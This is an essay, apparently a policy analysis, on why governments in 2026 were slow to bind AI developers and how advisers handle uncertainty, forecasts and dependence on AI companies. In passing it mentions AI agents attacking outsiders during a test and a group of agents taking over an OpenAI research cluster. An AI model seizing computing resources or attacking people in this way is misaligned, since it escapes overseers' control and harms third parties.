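On a hopeful reading of the year, serious evidence arrived before a catastrophe and changed what governments did. An administration that had rejected AI regulation signed an order within weeks of Mythos, got six companies to accept outside auditors, and then gave them deadlines. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests companies already treat the government's views as more than advice. In a few months, vague calls to do something about AI became detailed bills. A supporter of waiting could say legislators are now writing better laws than they would have in 2024, because they know about agents that attack outsiders during a test.

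The less hopeful reading is that much of the evidence was damage that had already happened. Companies also control most of the evidence. Wiblin lists questions that he thinks Congress should make company staff answer under oath, including what happened in another incident, when a group of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster, and whether companies have withheld embarrassing safety results. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, leading House Democrats have asked, but not required, five companies to report incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. After eight months of warnings, the federal response to developers still consisted mainly of promises.

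Both accounts are accurate, but the hopeful one relies too much on the absence of a catastrophe. In any year without a disaster, the warnings will have come before one. The year's evidence is also mostly about cyberattacks, which a victim can notice within days. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, there might be no visible sign until people fell ill. The hopeful account is stronger on the direction of policy, which has clearly changed. Whether it has changed fast enough depends on how soon the next serious danger arrives.

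### Was it knowledge or political will?

Better tests and more reporting would help if governments were slow because they knew too little, but would mainly give them more warnings to ignore if they knew enough and didn't want to act.

Several events suggest that a lack of political will held Washington back more than a lack of evidence did. The first bill was ready on the day of the Mythos warning. Trump cited America's lead in AI as his reason for calling off the May signing, and he didn't ask for better evidence. According to Wiblin, the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly about AI, did the most to build support in Congress. Neither was a test result, and people in the field learned little new from the resignation.

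The government's handling of chip exports is a useful comparison. Lau and colleagues write that Commerce Department officials had spent months investigating an Nvidia customer in Singapore suspected of smuggling advanced chips to China, and that the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The company was still not on Commerce's trade blacklist when a scandal over its links with Nvidia broke on October 29. Commerce closed a loophole on the overseas rental of chips 18 days later and blacklisted the company a week after that. Officials may already have been preparing these steps, and Commerce says it followed proper procedure. But the sequence suggests that a government can impose binding rules within weeks when it has the legal power and strong political reasons to use it.

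Some of the failures still came from ignorance. Lieu and Moran's bill would not have covered the incident that prompted it. Parekh reports that the European Union's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release, which left it unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face attack, even though the EU has the most detailed AI law. The EU appointed its scientific panel on frontier models only in June, and its AI safety unit has about 40 people. After a meeting in September, European commissioners were still asking whether tougher rules would cost Europe too much if nobody else followed. More staff and better information would have helped with the first two problems, but not with the fear of acting alone.

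Lack of will and lack of knowledge are also hard to separate, because people act on what they believe. Parekh says Trump has called AI safety risks a "hoax". A president who believes that is unlikely to want strict rules, and a technical report may not persuade him.

The voting rules of the US Congress are another obstacle. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats need four Republicans. To override a veto they would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Hashim thinks that a strong bill could pass in the first few months of 2027, and that a weakened Trump might sign it. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) says Congress is unlikely to be able to enact a different AI policy without his signature. Wiblin agrees that an override would be hard and adds that legislators might have to weaken a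 bill until it was of little use. Hashim's forecast depends on Trump changing his mind, so the more cautious view looks safer.

Congress can still do a lot. Wiblin suggests attaching money for the government's AI testing centre to the annual defence bill, which is hard to veto. The Senate can also hold up unsuitable nominees, and both houses can demand documents and testimony. He expects large majorities for some narrower measures, such as chip export controls and requiring companies to protect model weights from theft.

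### What this means for the five positions

The year's events pose a problem for people who would wait for evidence, because waiting only works if governments act once the evidence arrives. They pose less of a problem for Dean Ball's version, because the accord calls for roughly the private checks on companies that he wanted. His version still depends on auditors finding and reporting real failures, and the first auditors may have only just started work. Someone who wanted evidence before supporting binding rules should now be able to say whether the Hugging Face attack was enough, and if not, what would be.

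Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the June order's work on hospitals, banks and software repair, which is the kind of resilience they recommend and which an administration hostile to regulation approved. But they also warned that governments tend to neglect such work, and the cuts at the cybersecurity agency support that warning. If the obstacle is political will, resilience has no natural advantage over restriction, because legislators have to keep funding it long after news coverage ends.

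Binding rules take a long time to make, which supports acting before the proof arrives. But a government that would not bind developers after a real attack would have been even less likely to do so before one. Advocates of early rules may therefore achieve more by changing politicians' incentives than by producing another risk assessment. A new group called Irreplaceable is trying this with a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development. AP says the campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s.

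The lesson is clearest for those who want to prepare now and decide later. Wiblin expects that another shocking event could make the willingness to act 10 or 100 times greater, and that many of the politicians involved will know little about AI. He wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think. The Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, is a good argument for drafting early. But preparation preserves more of a rule's benefit during a delay only if the government eventually uses what it has prepared, and a trigger law would need the same president's signature as any other bill.

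Officials looking for policies that work in several futures should consider political futures as well as technical ones. A licensing system that needs Trump's support fails if he vetoes it. Money for testing in the defence bill could survive his opposition to new rules, and state reporting laws don't need his approval. Both measures are weaker than a licensing system, but they would give a later Congress better evidence and more people able to interpret it.

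## How uncertainty changes the work of those who advise governments

Ministers and legislators rarely have time to study tests of AI models or compare forecasts themselves, so they rely on civil servants, think-tank researchers and independent commentators. These advisers can't predict what AI will do either. They also have careers to protect, and uncertainty gives them reasons to say less, or sometimes more, than they believe.

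### False alarms and silence

An adviser who is unsure about a danger can err by raising a false alarm or by failing to warn. Suppose a needless precaution would do society 10 units of harm, and a disaster that the precaution could have prevented would do 1,000. A warning is then worth giving if the chance of disaster is above about 1%. But suppose the adviser would lose 10 units of reputation for a false alarm and only 20 for missing the disaster, because most colleagues missed it too. The adviser then gains from speaking up only if the chance is above one in three. Between 1% and 33%, the adviser is better off keeping quiet even though a warning would benefit the public.

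These numbers are invented, and the incentives differ by job. A commentator who depends on readers may gain attention from a dramatic prediction and lose little if it turns out to be wrong. So officials should probably expect too few warnings from inside government and too many from outside.

British advisers seem to have stayed silent for too long before ChatGPT. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), a critical account of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, quotes a report by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank. The report found that the government's advisory channels had overlooked language models and transformers, the design behind today's models, until ChatGPT made headlines. People in the industry had predicted some of the advances and warned privately of major risks. The Alan Turing Institute spent 2023 defending itself, so its silence eventually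 damaged its reputation, but this came too late to help the government prepare.

One remedy is to give someone the job of warning the government. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute*. Geoffrey Irving, a research director there, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that it has done a great deal to sharpen discussion of AI risks within government. He is not a neutral judge of his own employer, but it is plausible that officials find it easier to raise a strange-sounding danger when a public body already studies it.

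Advisers who discuss transformative AI have also risked ridicule. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, people worried about extreme risks argued with optimists from Meta, and the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* notes that some in the technology world mocked the worried side as "doomers". The subject is now more respectable but still awkward. The Spectator (2026) quotes a view that a government that really believed AGI was coming would treat it "like a national emergency". An official who believes it therefore risks looking insincere by recommending only routine measures or eccentric by recommending emergency ones.

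A forecast doesn't determine the right policy, though that dilemma assumes it does. Dean Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, yet he told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". An adviser can accept either his forecast or his view of government without accepting the other.

### Why modest advice is easier to give

In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview given soon after he left the White House, Ball said the chief of staff could look only about ten days ahead. He said career staff sometimes sent him policy recommendations with almost no context and two hours to approve them. Formal titles mattered little, and people gained influence by being useful in meetings. An adviser who keeps raising a 5% chance of something terrible in 2030 may be invited to few meetings and so have little influence.

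A government document also needs approval from every department with a stake in it. Ball says most government strategies on AI stop after observing that it will bring benefits and risks, which every department can approve because it commits them to nothing. To keep the Action Plan from stopping there, he sent each agency only the parts of the draft that concerned it, in what amounted to 20 to 40 separate reviews. Agencies saw the whole plan only at the last minute, and even then he asked them to approve only their own parts. The final plan made more than 90 recommendations.

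The plan was very specific, but Ball limited it to actions that agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets. This made the plan easier to carry out but ruled out anything that needed a new law or new money, including much of what people who expect transformative AI ask for.

British advisers describe similar habits. Paul Monks, who spent five years as a chief scientific adviser, says in Civil Service World's *'You have to check the ego at the door'* that science has to be "more pragmatic and less idealistic" when dealing with policy. The head of a Cabinet Office foresight team writes in the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis* that "when my team faces uncertainty, we produce scenarios". Scenarios are useful, but they also let a team avoid saying which future it expects or recommending what the minister should do. The *International AI Safety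 Report* openly makes no recommendations.

Modest advice is sometimes correct, and being uncontroversial doesn't make a no-regret policy worse. But if an adviser recommends only measures that nobody opposes, a minister can't tell whether the evidence supports nothing bolder or the adviser was being cautious. The adviser could make this clearer by also naming the most important measure that would be right only if AI proved transformative, and explaining why they don't recommend it yet.

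### Depending on the companies

Advisers also need information that AI companies control. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his officials in Downing Street (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). In a speech that autumn, Sunak said that Britain's efforts "depend on collaboration with the AI companies themselves" (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*). He said Britain was well placed to create a safety institute partly because the companies had given it "privileged access to their models".

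A company that gives access to its models voluntarily can also withdraw it, so government testers have some reason to avoid embarrassing the company, even if nobody threatens them. An article in PoliticsHome before the summit argued that companies must not "mark their own homework", and that governments had until then lacked the skills and infrastructure to judge the models themselves. Hiring experts provides the skills but doesn't secure access, which is a good argument for a legal right to test.

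Many of the experts have worked for AI companies or will later, as Irving and Ball did. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, disclosed in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2026) that he now advises Anthropic and other companies. He tells students who want to influence policy to "get closer to the tech". For frontier models, that often means getting closer to the companies that build them. Banning such moves would deprive governments of some of their best-informed people, so disclosure and waiting periods between jobs are more practical.

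In December 2025, Leicht argued in *Threading the Needle* that Anthropic could no longer be a neutral authority, a policy advocate and a political renegade all at once. It is hard for officials to tell when a company is speaking against its own interests and might therefore deserve more trust. Anthropic's warning about Mythos, for example, delayed sales of the model but also supported the rules the company wanted. It is safer to ask for the test results behind a company's claims and have someone independent repeat the most important tests.

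### Why forecasts rarely become policy

Anton Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who has worked in parliament and government in Germany and the European Union. In *Powerless Predictions* (2025), he argued that people who forecast AI carefully had so little success in politics because almost nobody works out what the forecasts mean for political strategy. Some people estimate when AI will gain particular abilities, and others draft and promote policies, but the policies hardly reflect the estimates.

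Suppose forecasters expect AI to replace many junior office workers before it makes catastrophic misuse easy. A political strategist would conclude from this, though the forecast doesn't say so, that unions will soon care about AI. A group wanting their support should therefore start working with them now and have a proposal they could endorse by the time the layoffs begin. Some professionals told Leicht that such planning happens in private. He doubts it, because past campaigns would have fitted the forecasts better if it did.

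Leicht thinks this matters more for AI than for most subjects. The pacing problem affects proposals as well as laws. Politicians know little about AI and have few fixed positions, so a shock can change their minds. Because economic and geopolitical interests favour rapid progress, advocates rarely win except in short "policy windows", such as after the first major misuse or the first visible job losses.

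His examples support only part of this. He says compute thresholds were becoming less precise, which advocates failed to anticipate, and that this contributed to the veto of SB 1047. But Newsom later signed SB 53, which has the same threshold and much lighter duties, so the burden on companies probably mattered more.

Leicht also blames advocates for not foreseeing that their close ties to one party would lead to the repeal of President Biden's AI order. But any president can revoke an executive order, so to foresee the repeal they needed to predict the result of the 2024 election. He says they also failed to foresee that commercial interest in AI would turn governments, particularly France's, against the safety summits, and that developers would have good reasons to prevent simple misuse. Some advocates exaggerated near-term harms and lost credibility when the harms didn't appear.

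Most of these are failures to predict politics and business, so better charts of AI progress would have done little to prevent them. Leicht partly accepts this, since he wants advocates to take their own predictions about public attention more seriously. But it means the missing work needs people who understand elections and lobbying at least as much as it needs people who understand AI.

The events of 2026 support his argument better. The Hugging Face attack opened a policy window, but the first bill that followed would probably not have covered the attack. However, the window has stayed open longer than he led readers to expect, and legislators were still producing more detailed bills in December.

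### A forecast that did become policy

Buchanan's account of American controls on chip exports is the best counterexample. When he joined the White House in 2021, he believed that AI would be central to national security and that computing power would largely determine who led in it. He says he "couldn't prove" either belief. His evidence was a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and the performance of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He and a few colleagues persuaded senior staff, and the government restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

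Work on the rule was slow. Someone in a meeting congratulated "Professor Buchanan" on the theory and told him that "what we're doing here is practice". Buchanan found the process cumbersome but thinks some delay was right, because the rule would hurt Nvidia, a very large American company, and cut China off from an important technology.

This group turned a forecast about computing power into a specific rule that an existing agency could enforce, which Leicht says almost nobody does. They also made sure the rule didn't depend on the most controversial part of the forecast. They justified it by pointing to the use of advanced chips in nuclear weapons work and codebreaking, so colleagues who doubted that AI would become very powerful could still agree.

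That is a sensible way to build support, but if the official case for a policy leaves out the belief that motivated it, later officials won't know which evidence should make them reconsider the policy. Someone who knew only about the nuclear argument, for example, would see no reason to review the chip controls if more computing power stopped producing better AI.

Buchanan is also describing a forecast that he thinks came true, and people give fewer interviews about forecasts that failed. An accurate forecast also doesn't prove that the policy worked. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. Buchanan says he would have set some technical limits differently and acted faster on others.

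### Should advisers bet on one future?

Leicht recommends that each advocacy organisation choose one fairly specific prediction and organise its hiring, alliances and proposals around it. For example, a group that expects job losses to come first would work with unions for years, so that politicians would see it as an authority when the losses came. If the prediction proved wrong, the group might become irrelevant, but Leicht accepts that risk because other groups would have chosen other predictions.

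Suppose five futures are equally likely. An advisory group that specialises in one of them has 10 units of influence if that future arrives and none otherwise, while a group that prepares a little for all five has 1 unit whatever happens. Specialising therefore yields 2 units on average, twice as much as spreading the effort. If five groups each specialise in a different future, one of them will be well prepared, but if they all choose the same one, there's an 80% chance that none will be.

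The advice therefore works only if the groups bet on different predictions. Leicht relies on funders and some coordination to keep the bets varied, but many of these groups read the same forecasts and seek money from the same donors. A group whose survival depends on one prediction has a strong reason to keep finding evidence for it, as a company does for its product. A labour ministry can't follow this advice, because it has to serve the public whatever happens. It would do better to consult several specialised groups and treat each as an advocate.

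Leicht is warier of detailed plans in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*. He argues that policies written now for superintelligence will mostly miss the point, because nobody knows enough about such systems. He would instead prepare governments to make good decisions later, by limiting the disruption from human-level AI and bringing in people who understand the technology. The two essays are compatible if the bets concern the next few years. But he assumes a substantial gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, and says his argument doesn't suit people who expect a very rapid jump. That exception has become harder to ignore since METR reported this autumn that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

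### Showing what the advice depends on

Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends that anyone who bases a policy on an assumption state that assumption and consider what would follow if it were false. In Chatham House's example, officials who rely on AI improving steadily should work out what the policy would cost if progress flattened. They should also work out what it would cost if progress sped up, which the example leaves out.

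Chatham House also tells officials to ask whose interests an assumption serves. The assumption that AI will keep improving fast helps companies raise money and helps campaigners who want strict rules. A minister who wants to avoid the subject may prefer to assume that progress will stall. Knowing who benefits from an assumption is a reason to check it more carefully, though it can't show whether the assumption is true.

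Advisers can also state their confidence in numbers. In 1961, the American military chiefs gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion a "fair chance" of success. They apparently meant less than even, but President Kennedy thought they meant better odds than that. A figure such as 30% would have prevented the misunderstanding, though the estimate itself could still have been wrong. Using numbers also makes warnings less risky for advisers, because someone who gives a danger a 10% chance isn't proved wrong if it doesn't happen. If an adviser makes 50 such forecasts, about five of the events should occur, and if 20 do, the adviser has underestimated the risks.

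The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied political prediction for decades, found that many experts did little better than chance. But there is reasonable evidence, including his, that training, practice and regular scoring make people's forecasts more accurate. This evidence doesn't show that ministers who receive better forecasts choose better policies, and there seems to be no good study of that question for AI policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to rare catastrophes, for which nobody can build up a useful record.

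Even less evidence supports saying in advance what would change one's mind. Ball did so and kept his word, but one commentator's example is weak evidence that a government department would do the same.

### A vague recommendation, rewritten

Another of Chatham House's recommendations is to "hope for the best but plan for the worst". It explains that officials should act out the most harmful possible results of a policy and include measures to limit them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't tell a health minister what to fund or when to do more. A conditional version for hospital cybersecurity might read as follows, with invented figures:

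> The government should spend £20 million this year so that every hospital can restore its records from offline backups within two days. The department estimates a 15–30% chance that an AI-assisted attack will seriously disrupt hospitals in the next 12 months. It assumes such an attack would cost £300 million and the backups would halve the damage. The government should require hospitals to repair critical flaws within seven days if the AI Security Institute finds that a publicly available model can break into a test copy of a hospital network in at least half of its attempts. If no model succeeds in at least 10% of its attempts by next December, the government should keep the backups but review any further spending. The department's head of cybersecurity will report the results in June and December.

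The minister can now check the reasoning. The backups cost £20 million and would save £150 million in an attack, so they are worth buying if the chance of an attack is above about 13%. Every probability in the department's range is higher than that. A critic who thinks the chance is only 5% would expect to save £7.5 million and should oppose the spending, unless the backups would also help enough against ordinary attacks. Both sides would know that they disagree about the probability of an attack rather than the importance of hospitals.

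The rewritten version is also much easier to get wrong. The attack might cost less than £300 million, or the institute's test network might be easier to break into than a real hospital's. Nobody can show that "plan for the worst" was mistaken, which partly explains why advisers like such phrases. The threshold of half of all attempts is also a judgement, and the institute could miss an ability that attackers later find. There is little evidence that ministers make better decisions when advisers write this specifically, but the argument for doing so is that people can find and correct the mistakes.

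### Drafts that are ready in time

Ball concluded that the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas, and that people had to arrive with them "fully baked". He had done most of the research behind the Action Plan before he took the job. The government received more than 10,000 public comments on the plan, and he found a small number extremely useful, mostly those that proposed something specific. After reading comments from groups such as dairy farmers, he wanted a section on agriculture, but he left it out because he had too few proposals he felt sure of and no time to develop more.

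Buchanan similarly says that he and others had worked out the theory behind the chip controls in 2019 and 2020, before they had any power to use it. The two men's accounts make preparation the best supported of the practices, but the evidence is still weak because both men got their ideas adopted, and nobody has counted the careful drafts that officials never read.

Drafts also go out of date, especially if two years pass before a crisis in which they can be used. Someone has to be responsible for each draft, check its assumptions every few months and know which official would use it.

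Preparing drafts in advance also favors organizations with more money. AI companies can pay for more lawyers and drafts than most charities or universities can, and Anthropic was already showing legislators its own bill in October. An official with ten days to respond to a crisis will be tempted to start from whatever text is available, so governments should have civil servants write some drafts beforehand.
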